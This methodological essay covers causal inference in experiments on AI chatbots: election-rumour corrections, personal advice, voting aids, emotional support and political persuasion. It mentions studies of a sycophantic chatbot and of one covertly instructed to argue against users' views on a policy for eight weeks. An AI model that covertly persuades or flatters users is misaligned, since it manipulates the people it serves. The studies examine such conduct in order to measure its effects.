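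The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,480 people who barely used the chatbot sent no messages, how many sent one and how many sent two. The table shows how much this could matter, given that 29.3 per cent of the people assigned a correction barely engaged.

| Effect on people who barely engaged | Implied effect on engaged people |
|---|---|
| None | −0.45 |
| A third of them moved half as much as engaged people, the rest not at all | −0.42 |
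| All of them moved half as much as engaged people | −0.37 |
| The same as on engaged people | −0.32 |

If the corrections moved barely engaged people in the same direction as engaged people, and by no more, the average effect on engaged people is between −0.32 and −0.45. The reduction could be larger if the opening question made some people who ignored it more suspicious of elections. For example, if rumour belief rose by an average of 0.1 points among barely engaged people, the effect on engaged people would be −0.49.

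The placebo also has to leave belief in the rumours unchanged. Laws that take the vote away from people with convictions bear on whether elections are fair, so Linegar and colleagues tested whether the order of the two placebo subjects affected the results. They found little sign that it did, but acknowledged that this test can't detect an effect that both subjects share. If engaging with the placebo lowered belief in the rumours by 0.1 points, the effect of the corrections on engaged people, compared with no conversation, would be about −0.56.

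### How much selection could matter

If monotonicity holds, everyone who would engage with the chat about rumours would also engage with the placebo chat. The share of engaged placebo users who would have given up on the chat about rumours is then (71.4 − 67.0) / 71.4, or 6.2 per cent, about 108 of the 1,743.

By the bias formula from the second section, these extra people change the engaged-only estimate by −0.062 times the gap between their rumour belief after the placebo and that of the always-engaged group. The researchers adjusted for earlier rumour belief, party and a conspiracy-thinking score, so only a gap between people who are alike on these measures would bias the estimate. If the extra people were half a point more inclined to believe the rumours, selection would exaggerate the effect by 0.03 points. The gap would have to be 2.3 points for selection to explain the whole difference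 between −0.320 and −0.463. To explain all of the −0.463, it would have to be 7.4 points on a 10-point scale, which is implausible.

The results by party also suggest that selection was modest. Rescaling each party's effect by its own engagement share gives −0.46 for Republicans, −0.40 for independents and −0.41 for Democrats, compared with engaged-only estimates of −0.46, −0.41 and −0.46. Strong selection would probably have separated the two Republican figures most, because Republicans had the largest difference in engagement, but those figures are identical. This is only weak evidence because the standard error for each party is about 0.1 or more.

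Linegar and colleagues report worst-case trimming bounds of −0.48 and −0.14 around a simple difference of −0.31 in how much rumour belief changed. The bounds account for people who left the survey. In the correction arm, 66.3 per cent of those assigned finished it, compared with 67.9 per cent in the placebo arm. The bounds describe people who would have finished the survey in either arm, including those who ignored the chatbot, so they are not bounds on the effect for engaged people.

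The same figures allow a rough calculation for engagement.

1. The exact completion rates are 2,669 / 4,027 = 66.28 per cent and 2,762 / 4,066 = 67.93 per cent, so the researchers had to trim 2.43 per cent of the placebo arm.
2. The published bounds lie 0.17 points either side of the estimate. Trimming 2.43 per cent from one tail of a normal distribution moves its average by 0.0585 standard deviations. The change in rumour belief would therefore have a standard deviation of 0.17 / 0.0585, or 2.9 points.
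3. For engagement, the share to trim is 6.22 per cent, which moves a normal average by 0.131 standard deviations, or 0.131 × 2.9 = 0.38 points.
4. The bounds around the engaged-only estimate are −0.463 ± 0.38, or about −0.84 and −0.08.

This calculation ignores sampling error. It also combines chatbot engagement rates with an estimate that includes article readers.

The assumption of a normal distribution is doubtful too. Another of the paper's analyses gives a standard error of 0.057 for the chatbot's effect on the same change in belief among 4,808 people. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.057 × √4,808 / 2, or 2.0 points, rather than 2.9. This is probably because most people's answers moved very little and a few moved a great deal. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.0 would give a margin of 0.26 rather than 0.38, and bounds of −0.72 and −0.20.

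If engaged people's answers varied as much as everyone's, the published bounds limit the margin whatever the shape of the distribution. Trimming 6.2 per cent must move the average at least as far as trimming 2.4 per cent did, so the margin is at least 0.17. The bounds also imply that the 2.4 per cent with the most extreme changes were about 6.8 points from the average. The margin would reach its upper limit, 0.45, if the next 3.8 per cent were equally extreme. That is very unlikely, and 0.38 is probably somewhat high too.

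Even with a margin of 0.45, the bounds stay just below zero, but allowing for sampling error would extend them past it. With a margin of 0.38, the bound nearest zero is little more than one standard error from it. Dropout from the survey makes the problem slightly worse. If all the article readers who finished the survey count as engaged, engaged finishers were 46.9 per cent of those assigned a correction and 50.8 per cent of those assigned the placebo. Trimming for both losses at once would remove 7.7 per cent and raise the margin from 0.38 to about 0.46.

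The monotonicity assumption matters more than any of these details. Some people surely enjoy arguing about election fraud but would find a chat about their voting plans dull. With a standard deviation of 2.9, the bounds would include zero if about half a per cent of people would engage only with the chat about rumours. With a standard deviation of 2.0, the share needed would be slightly under 2 per cent. Trimming alone therefore can't establish that the corrections worked on people who would engage with either conversation.

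### The effect on people who would engage

The full-sample result provides better evidence because it includes the answers of people who barely engaged. Assignment to a correction reduced average rumour belief by 0.32 points. The average effect on people who would engage was at least that large, unless the correction reduced belief more among people who barely engaged than among those who stayed, or the placebo itself raised rumour belief. This conclusion does not require assuming monotonicity or comparing the engaged people in the two arms.

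A reasonable estimate for the would-engage group is therefore a reduction of 0.32 to 0.45 points immediately after reading the rumours, or roughly 0.2 to 0.6 allowing for sampling error. By the same reasoning, the reduction after the election was between 0.20 and 0.28 points, with proportionally more uncertainty. The engaged-only figure of 0.463 is just outside the first range and well within sampling error, but we can't tell from the study whether it is close because selection was negligible or because two errors offset each other. For instance, the true effect could be −0.42 because some two-message users read a correction, and selection could have added the other −0.04.

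If the chat about rumours only put people off, the always-engaged group is the same as the would-engage group, and the same estimate applies to both. If it also attracted some people, the two groups differ, and the published figures don't show how the effect was divided between them.

The researchers could narrow the range without a new experiment by reporting how many people in each arm sent zero, one or two messages, and how many had the first correction on their screen. They could then count everyone who saw any part of a correction as engaged. A future version of the experiment could also use late randomisation. In this version, the chatbot named election fraud in its first line, so even the decision to send a first message could depend on the arm.

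## AI advice and the people who follow it

The election-rumour chatbot could influence anyone who read its messages. When someone asks an AI whether to change jobs or see a doctor, the effect of the advice depends largely on what she then does. This adds a second kind of selection, because people choose whether to consult the AI and then whether to act on its advice.

Like engagement, following advice is a post-treatment variable, but it is harder to study. If the control group got no advice, its members had none to follow or reject. The advice also depends on what each person told the AI, so two people who "followed the advice" may have done different things.

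### Comparing followers with non-followers

Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 poor sleepers to stop drinking coffee after noon, and stopping would give each of them 20 more minutes of sleep a night. Of these, 400 had already decided to stop and are also going to bed earlier, which adds another 40 minutes. Another 200 stop because of the advice, and the other 400 ignore it.

The 600 followers gain an average of (400 × 60 + 200 × 20) / 600 = 46.7 minutes, while the non-followers gain nothing. Comparing the two groups gives an apparent effect of about 47 minutes, more than double the true effect of giving up afternoon coffee. Offering the advice has an even smaller effect, adding an average of 4 minutes per person. The advised group gains an average of 28 minutes, but a control group would gain 24 without the advice, because the 400 people who had already decided to stop would still gain 60 minutes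 each.

A similar problem arises when advice is easier for some people to follow than for others. Someone with a quiet week can take up evening walks more easily than someone working nights, and would probably have slept better even without the walks.

### Why dividing by the share who followed usually fails

Researchers should divide the 4-minute effect by the difference between the two groups in the share who gave up afternoon coffee, which is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. This gives 4 / 0.2 = 20 minutes. Dividing by the 60 per cent who followed the advice gives 6.7 minutes, which is too low because most of them would have stopped anyway. To measure the difference, researchers must ask both groups about coffee, so they need to know beforehand what the chatbot will recommend.

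Even then, the method needs the exclusion restriction, which can fail because hearing advice can change the outcome even for someone who rejects it. For example, people who keep drinking coffee might lie awake worrying about it. If the 400 who ignored the advice each lost 5 minutes of sleep, the effect of assignment would fall to 2 minutes and the estimate to 10 minutes. If some of them instead switched to tea and slept better, the estimate would be too high.

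As noted earlier, an AI's reasons can also influence people who reject its advice. People seem to pay attention to those reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice.

### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot discussed a problem with the person's health, career or relationships in eight versions, and a hobby or interest in the ninth. About 95 per cent of participants returned two to three weeks later, with no sign that dropout differed between groups.

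Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who discussed hobbies, where the chatbot also made suggestions. The gap doesn't show how much more readily people follow advice about serious matters, because trying a new recipe is a different act from confronting a manager.

The researchers combined several questionnaires into one well-being score. The table shows differences in how much that score had changed since before the conversation.

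| Comparison | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice minus hobbies, everyone assigned | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Followers minus non-followers, personal advice | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Followers minus non-followers, hobbies | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Only the first row compares randomly assigned groups. Discussing a personal problem left people feeling slightly worse than discussing a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

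The other two rows compare people by whether they later said they had followed the advice. Followers' well-being had already improved more by the end of the conversation, before they could act on the advice, so acting on it can't have caused this early gap. The early gap was nearly half the size of the later one among people who got personal advice, and about three-quarters in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that followers may have been more ready to change their lives, or more inclined to report what they thought the researchers expected. The gaps grew over the following weeks, but motivated people might have improved during that time anyway, and the uncertainty intervals for the two dates overlap.

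The trial also shows why dividing an effect by the share of people who followed the advice can mislead. Dividing the immediate effect of −0.09 by that share, 0.756, gives −0.12, which would be the harm from following the advice. But nobody had yet had time to follow it, so the conversation itself must have changed how people felt.

Within the advice groups, the researchers also randomised whether the chatbot had personal details about the participant. Having them raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05. Both are valid, though imprecise, estimates of the effect of personalisation. Dividing the second effect by the first gives 0.05 / 0.041 = 1.2, eleven times the gap in well-being between followers and non-followers. This ratio would not be a valid estimate of the effect of following the advice even in a huge trial,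 because personalisation can also change the advice given to people who would have followed either version.

People were also more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had flattered them. The researchers warn against concluding that the flattery persuaded them, since participants help shape the conversation. Someone who wants approval may draw more flattery from a chatbot and also be more inclined to follow its advice.

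### Working out what advice the control group would have received

The effect of political advice is also hard to estimate because the advice can push people in opposite directions. If a chatbot moves half its users towards one party and half towards another, its average effect on support for either party may be close to zero.

This makes weak average effects hard to interpret. For *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), Velez, Green and Sevi built a chatbot that gives voters personalised information from official party documents. In three experiments with young adults, it improved their knowledge of party positions but had weaker effects on how they rated the parties or intended to vote. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) randomly assigned California voters either a chatbot or a traditional digital guide to the state's 2024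 referendums. Access to the chatbot improved answers to in-depth questions but had no clear effect on turnout or on which way people voted. These are useful estimates of the average effect of offering voters such a tool, but they don't rule out changes of mind in opposite directions that cancelled out.

Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, avoided this problem by studying a conventional website rather than an AI. The site asks for opinions on 25 policy issues, then ranks the parties by how closely they match. Before the 2024 UK general election, the researchers sent a random half of about 3,350 voters to the site and asked the rest the same 25 questions without showing them a ranking. A fixed formula turns the answers into a ranking, so the researchers could calculate what advice the control group would have received. They could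 then compare voters who saw a particular party ranked first with voters who would have seen the same party ranked first.

Seeing the ranking raised people's stated likelihood of ever voting for their top-ranked party by 0.6 points on a 0–10 scale. After the election, the effect was 0.2 points. The ranking also initially raised the share who intended to vote for that party by 3.7 percentage points. The effect on actual votes was 1.6 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was 6.7 points among voters who had been undecided. When the researchers measured only how many people switched parties, regardless of which party ranked first, they found no effect. Most earlier experiments had used this measure.

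This analysis doesn't require deciding who "followed" the advice. It also mostly avoids the problem of who consulted the site, because 99.7 per cent of the people sent there completed it. They needed a code from the results page to finish the survey and get paid.

No fixed formula predicts what a chatbot will say in an open conversation. But researchers could ask everyone to write down their question, generate the chatbot's first reply to each, and then randomly choose half of the people to see their reply. Among people whose replies gave similar advice, researchers could compare those who saw it with those who didn't. This works only for the first reply, because later ones depend on how the person responds.

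### Finding out who wants advice before assigning it

Researchers can account for the choice to consult an AI more easily if they record it before assignment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before each one, participants said which way they were leaning and whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about this decision or a later one. The researchers acted on one of these choices for 1 per cent of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Otherwise, they randomly assigned participants to one of the three conditions described earlier: no conversation, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

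The ordinary chatbot raised more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The effect was, if anything, larger for decisions on which people had wanted the chatbot's help. The control group had also been asked which decisions they wanted to discuss, so this is a fair comparison of decisions for which people did and didn't want advice. However, a question about which decisions to discuss can't identify people who would never consult an AI.

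The study also got nearly all participants to engage. Conversations had to last at least two and a half minutes, and participants whose conversations scored in the top half for being engaged and on-topic earned a bonus. The researchers excluded only one person for never replying after the opening message. Everyone made a final decision, whether or not they took the advice, so the researchers did not need to identify who had followed it. However, the results describe longer and more attentive conversations than some people would have chosen.

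Comparing the two chatbots also isolates the effect of the advice itself. The more sycophantic one brought opposing choices only 0.03 standard deviations closer together than no conversation did, which was indistinguishable from zero. The difference between this and the other chatbot's 0.22 is the effect of the chatbot's instructions on people already willing to talk. Late randomisation lets researchers make the same kind of comparison among people who seek out advice on their own.

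Germann and colleagues did something similar with real visitors to their website. They asked a random half about their party preferences before showing them the ranking, and the other half afterwards. Everyone in both groups had already chosen to seek advice, but this design can measure only immediate effects, because the first group sees the ranking shortly after answering.

The point at which researchers measure an outcome can also affect the estimate. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 adults in the United States on the Google Health App. It compared two chatbots that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment with a third that had minimal instructions. Participants who used the guided versions were more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask. The survey came immediately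 after the conversation, so it could easily miss people who left early, and selective dropout could then account for some of the difference.

### When a professional gets the advice

AI advice often goes to a professional making a decision about someone else. A judge, for example, may see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Researchers can randomise whether the judge sees the score, but how often she agrees with it doesn't measure its influence, because she might have made the same decisions without it.

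In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues instead classify cases by what the defendant would do if released or detained. They apply the method to a Wisconsin trial of a score called the Public Safety Assessment. In early data, showing judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions. This invented example, with 1,000 defendants in each arm, shows how an overall figure can hide important changes.

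| | Would be arrested again if released | Would not be arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants in each arm | 200 | 800 |
| Number judges detain without the score | 80 (40%) | 240 (30%) |
| Number judges detain with the score | 104 (52%) | 216 (27%) |

With the score, judges detain 24 more people who would have been arrested again and 24 fewer who wouldn't. They detain 320 people in each arm, so the totals don't show this difference.

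New arrests fall from 120 to 96, though researchers can't see which column a detained defendant belongs in. If detention always prevents a new arrest and the score affects arrests only through the judge's decision, judges must have detained 24 more people from the first column. Because the total number detained didn't change, they must also have released 24 more from the second. The second assumption, the exclusion restriction, is easier to believe here than for personal advice, because the defendant doesn't read the recommendation.

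The percentages in the table are harder to estimate because they require knowing how many detained defendants would have been arrested if released. Researchers can estimate this by assuming that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's decision is unrelated to what the defendant would do if released. Like principal ignorability, this assumption fails if an unrecorded detail matters, such as something the judge read in the case file.

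*Triage Score* (2026) tries to reduce this problem in a similar trial in Utah by using generative AI to account for the text of affidavits stating the grounds for arrest. It compares judges working alone, judges who see the score, and the algorithm deciding alone. Judges made every decision in the data, with or without the score, so conclusions about the algorithm alone depend more on assumptions about what defendants would have done.

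## From engaged participants to the wider public

Most people who get a text from a political chatbot never answer. To predict how such a chatbot would affect public opinion, researchers often measure its effect on people they have paid to talk with it, then multiply by the share of the public who would talk with it unpaid. This estimate can be badly wrong because the paid participants are not the same people as those who would talk with it unpaid, and the chatbot may affect the two groups differently.

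### What the multiplication assumes

If a message does nothing to the people who ignore it, then

effect per person reached = r × τ,

where r is the share of people who engage and τ is the average effect on them. This is the earlier calculation of the complier effect run backwards.

A forced-exposure study doesn't measure τ. It measures the average effect of the conversation on everyone the researchers paid, including people who would have ignored the chatbot at home. Let τ₀ be the effect that the conversation would have on those people if they held it. If the paid participants resemble the public, the study estimates

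F = r × τ + (1 − r) × τ₀.

Multiplying F by r gives the right answer only if τ and τ₀ are equal, that is, if people willing to talk with the chatbot are, on average, as easy to persuade as everyone else. Otherwise the product is off by r × (1 − r) × (τ₀ − τ).

When few people engage, F depends almost entirely on people who would never engage. Suppose a paid study finds an average shift of 5 points, and 1 per cent of the public would reply to the chatbot. Multiplying the two gives 0.05 points per person reached. If the people who reply already agree with the chatbot and don't move at all, the true figure is zero. If they are unusually open to argument and move by 20 points, it is 0.2, four times the estimate. The study could find 5 points in either case, because the people who would reply are only 1 per cent of its participants and hardly affect the average.

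The direction of the error is hard to guess. Many of the people who answer a candidate's text may already like the candidate, which would limit how much the chatbot can persuade them. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a policy (the 25th percentile of prior agreement) and 3.7 points among those who started out fairly supportive (the 75th). They suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move. But people who reply because they are undecided and want information may be easier to persuade than average.

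Payment also changes the conversation. The persuasive conversations in the first of those studies lasted a median of 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The τ in the multiplication has to be the effect of the conversation people would actually have, which might be only two lines long.

### A survey effect and a real advertisement

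Chen and colleagues measured both factors in the product. In their first survey experiment, 5,198 paid participants either talked with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges, watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or watched a video on another subject. The chatbot and the teacher were about equally persuasive. The researchers report that each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and that about 5 points remained five weeks later. Those figures are close to the averages of three questions about immigrants and college costs. On the in-state tuition question alone, the chatbot's effects were 15.5 and 6.9 points. In a second experiment, which used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and three different issues, the chatbot again had no consistent advantage.

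To find out how many people would talk with a chatbot outside a survey, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms. One offered a dollar for a conversation, and another offered nothing. The table shows each engagement rate multiplied by the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks.

| Advertisement and definition of a conversation | People reached | Conversations | Share who engaged | Implied effect per person reached, in points |
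|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, at least one statement | 14,523 | 55 | 0.38% | 0.019 |
| Paid, at least one statement | 8,253 | 102 | 1.24% | 0.062 |
| Paid, at least two statements | 8,253 | 73 | 0.88% | 0.044 |

An effect of 0.044 percentage points means one extra supporter for about every 2,260 people who see the advertisement. Nobody is likely to check this figure directly, because an experiment comparing everyone reached with a control group would need about 20 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

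The transcripts suggest that people engaged less with the chatbot on Meta than in the survey. Of the 248 people who came to the chatbot through the paid advertisement, 59 per cent typed nothing, so the median visitor saw only an opening question with no argument in it. At least 66 of the 168 people who claimed the dollar also typed nothing. In the survey experiment, the median participant took four turns and typed almost 100 words. Chen and colleagues warn that their survey participants were more willing to engage than people on Meta, and that their results may therefore overstate how well chatbot persuasion would work in practice.

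### The price of a vote

The same figures give a cost per "vote", meaning one more person who supports the policy about a month later. The unpaid advertisement cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in twenty produces a vote, that is $74 per vote. The paid advertisement cost $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per vote. Recruiting people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, would cost $48 per vote. Chen and colleagues estimate $100 per vote for ordinary campaign video.

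The estimate of $53 per vote depends on counting everyone who typed at least one statement. If only conversations with two or more statements persuade anyone, the paid advertisement costs about $73 per vote, almost the same as the unpaid one.

The assumption about how well the video would work outside the survey matters far more. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's survey effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest, 1 per cent, which reduces the video's effect from 5 points to 0.05. They left the chatbot's effect at 5 points. At $50 for a thousand showings, the video then costs $100 per vote. With the median answer it would cost about $7, and it would match the cheapest chatbot option if it retained just 2.1 per cent of its survey effect.

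The researchers call this choice conservative, and for a risk assessment it is, because it makes the chatbot look as dangerous as the evidence allows. The chatbot also needs a smaller discount than the video, because the engagement rate already excludes people who paid no attention. But it surely needs some discount, given how little most visitors typed. The finding that chatbots persuade more cheaply therefore rests mainly on treating the two methods differently.

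Chen and colleagues rely more on the difficulty of scaling up. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain an estimated 57,000 votes. The second estimate assumes that everyone else would respond like the first 8,253 people, and that a campaign's advertisement would do as well as a university's. The researchers note that university sponsors tend to get higher response rates in survey recruitment, so the estimate may be too high.

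### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued quietly

People who never answer a political text may still use a chatbot every day for recipes or homework. If its owner instructed it to argue for a policy whenever the subject came up, it could reach people without an advertisement. Joshua Kalla, who worked on the study just described, tested this in a field experiment. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports assigning 3,160 participants at random to one of three conditions:

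- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

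The small effect of assignment is consistent with two explanations. Hardly anyone may have discussed the policy with the chatbot, in which case the effect could be much larger in a period when many people ask about politics. Or plenty of people may have discussed it but not been persuaded by a few sentences of argument in the middle of another task.

If the modified chatbot behaved normally until the topic came up, the average effect on the users with whom the topic came up is 0.034 divided by their share of all users. The table shows the result for several possible shares.

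| Share of users with whom the topic came up | Implied average effect on them, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 5% | 0.68 |

If about 9 per cent of people were exposed to the covert argument, it would be as persuasive among them as the open conversation, and the whole difference between the two results would come from how few people were exposed. If 50 per cent were exposed, most of the difference would come from the argument's weaker effect on those people.

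The estimate is also subject to sampling error. If the three groups were equal in size and people's earlier answers predicted half the variation in their later ones, the standard error would be about 0.03. The confidence interval around 0.034 would then run from roughly −0.03 to 0.09. If the topic came up with half of users, the effect on them would be at most about 0.19, well below the 0.36 for the open conversation. If it came up with a tenth of users, the interval for the effect on those users would run from −0.3 to 0.9, and we would learn very little about how persuasive the covert arguments were.

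The two treatments also differed in timing. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, while some covert arguments could have been weeks old when participants answered the final questions. More than half of the effect in Chen and colleagues' survey had disappeared after five weeks, so fading could explain part of the gap.

Researchers can use this design to separate these explanations, because users of the unmodified chatbot would bring up the policy too. The two chatbots should behave identically until a person first mentions the policy, so the first mention comes before treatment in both groups. Researchers could therefore compare the people in each group who raised the topic at least once, just as ghost ads identify people who would have seen an advertisement. Using the number of times people raised it could bias the comparison, because someone irritated by the chatbot's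 arguments might avoid the subject afterwards or use the chatbot less.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment strongly supports this conclusion for a chatbot that waits for one particular economic policy to come up. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that raises the subject itself, or about voters who ask an AI how to vote. Those voters have chosen something close to an openly persuasive conversation.

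### Recording what people would choose

Researchers can combine random assignment with choice to test whether willing people are easier to persuade. The political scientists Brian Gaines and James Kuklinski proposed such a design in 2011. It adds a third group to the usual treatment and control groups, and people in the third group choose whether to receive the treatment. The following example is invented.

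| Arm | Average support for a policy |
|---|---|
| Nobody talks with the chatbot | 50.0 |
| Everybody talks with the chatbot | 55.2 |
| People choose, and 20 per cent pick the chatbot | 50.4 |

Because people were assigned at random, all three arms contain the same mix of people. The choice arm differs from the first arm only in that the 20 per cent who wanted the chatbot got it, so the effect on them is (50.4 − 50.0) / 0.2 = 2 points. The choice arm differs from the second arm in that the other 80 per cent didn't have to talk with the chatbot, so the effect on them is (55.2 − 50.4) / 0.8 = 6 points. Multiplying the forced effect of 5.2 points by the 20 per cent who would engage predicts a shift of 1.04 points, but letting people choose produced a shift of only 0.4 points.

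This calculation assumes that the chatbot affects a person equally whether she picked it or the researcher assigned it. It is also imprecise, because dividing by a small share magnifies the sampling error. With 1,000 people in each arm and a standard deviation of 25, the estimate for people who wanted the chatbot has a standard error of 5.6 points.

A more precise option is to ask everyone which they would prefer, then assign them at random regardless of the answer. Because the preference is measured before treatment, the researcher can compare the two forced arms separately among people who wanted the chatbot and people who didn't. In the example, each arm would have about 200 people who wanted it, and the standard error would fall to 2.5 points. Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson used preference designs to study partisan television news, where many earlier experiments had included viewers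 who would never choose to watch the channel.

People may not choose what they say they would choose. In 2019, Knox et al. and de Benedictis-Kessner et al. developed a design that checks this. Everyone states a preference, and the researcher then randomly assigns some people to a treatment and lets the rest choose. Their choices show how well stated preferences predict behaviour, and the researcher can work out how wrong the estimates could be when preferences and choices don't match.

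All these designs study only people who agreed to take part. Choosing a chatbot over a video when participants must pick one is also an easier decision than answering a stranger's text. The share who choose the chatbot is therefore a poor estimate of r, even if the design gives a good idea of whether willing people respond differently.

### Emotional support from a partner people did not choose

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the second design to compare AI with human listeners. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI chatbot or another participant. About two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk with either the chatbot or another participant by text for five minutes, and told them which it was.

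Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated the conversation higher than those who got a human, by 0.72 points for empathy, 1.09 for enjoyment, 1.15 for wanting to continue and 1.22 for satisfaction. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI had no statistically significant advantage on the first three ratings, but those who got it were 0.52 points more satisfied. A study that assigned everyone a partner and ignored their preferences would have averaged the two groups and found a general advantage for AI. Here, that average would underestimate how favourably people who choose the AI respond to it.

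A language model rated the AI's replies as about equally empathetic whichever partner people had wanted. Their preference therefore seems to have changed how they received the replies more than what the AI wrote.

The researchers excluded anyone who sent fewer than three messages or whose partner did. People already knew whom they were talking to, so some could have stopped typing because they were disappointed with their assignment. After all exclusions, 529 of the 596 people assigned to the AI remained (89 per cent). The human arm began with 1,069 people, about half of whom were there to listen. If 535 were there to share an experience, 78 per cent of them (415) remained.

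Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a conversation between two people fails if either stops replying. But the losses seem to have been uneven. Assuming two-thirds of each arm wanted the AI, as in the whole sample, about 90 per cent of those who wanted the AI and got it remained, compared with about 73 per cent of those who wanted it but got a human. Among people who wanted a human, about 86 per cent remained in each arm.

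Trimming bounds show how much this could matter. Removing a fifth of the people who wanted the AI and got it would bring their rate down to the lower one. The published standard error implies that empathy ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so trimming moves the average by about half a point in either direction. The AI's advantage in empathy among people who chose it would then be between 0.2 and 1.2 points, before allowing for sampling error. The main finding probably holds, but the size of the advantage is much less certain than the published intervals suggest. The bounds assume that everyone who would keep talking with a human would also keep talking with the AI.

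The share of people who engage is not fixed, which also complicates the multiplication. After the conversation, 70.1 per cent of people who had talked with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked with a human. The shift appeared even among people who had first asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, daily conversations also moved preferences towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. If one conversation makes people more willing to have another, an engagement rate measured this year may be too low for next year.

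### Does forced exposure overstate the danger?

Several writers argue that persuasion studies make AI look more dangerous than it is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that the best models now out-persuade human experts in studies, but argues that this doesn't carry over to the real world because an AI can't make people listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, suggests that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the studies imply.

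The use of AI in campaigns supports the claim about reach. In the Wisconsin race described in the first section, only about one voter in a hundred replied to the texts. The texts supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and went to voters the group behind them had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). If each of the 10,000 or so conversations had the 5-point effect from Chen and colleagues' survey, the texts would have gained Taylor only about 500 votes, or about 1,300 with the immediate effect of 13 points.

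These numbers also show why the lack of visible effects is weak evidence about how persuasive the conversations were. Taylor won easily, and nobody could detect 500 or 1,300 votes in such a lopsided result, so an AI could have won over a tenth of the people who talked with it without any visible effect on the election.

Unwanted outreach may also affect people who never engage. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion uses enforced exposure and leaves aside whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate. Participants in a paid study have agreed to talk, unlike the Cleveland voter who told Javaid that she gets up to five political texts a day and is "super, super annoyed" by them. If 1 per cent of people reply and move 5 points towards a candidate, an average loss of about 0.05 points among the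 other 99 per cent cancels out the gain. A forced-exposure study can't detect such a loss, because nobody in it can ignore the message.

The case for forced exposure is that it measures potency, or how much a conversation persuades the people who have it, and that potency may matter more as chatbot use grows. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics. If the share of voters who discuss an election with a persuasive AI rose from 1 to 20 per cent, a 5-point effect on each of them would raise the average effect across all voters from 0.05 points to 1 point, without any improvement in the AI. Researchers who had measured only the current effect per person reached would not have predicted this increase.

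AI models are also becoming more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found chatbots and campaign videos about equally persuasive in 2025. A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Forced exposure suits this kind of comparison because every model gets the same audience, so the ranking doesn't depend on who would have chosen to listen.

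The ranking might not hold outside the survey. In Hackenburg and colleagues' third study, AI moved attitudes by 12.8 percentage points and professional canvassers by 6.9, both in text conversations. AI would therefore have more effect per person contacted only if its engagement rate were at least 54 per cent of the canvassers' rate. It might well fall short of that against canvassers on doorsteps, although it can contact many more people for the same money.

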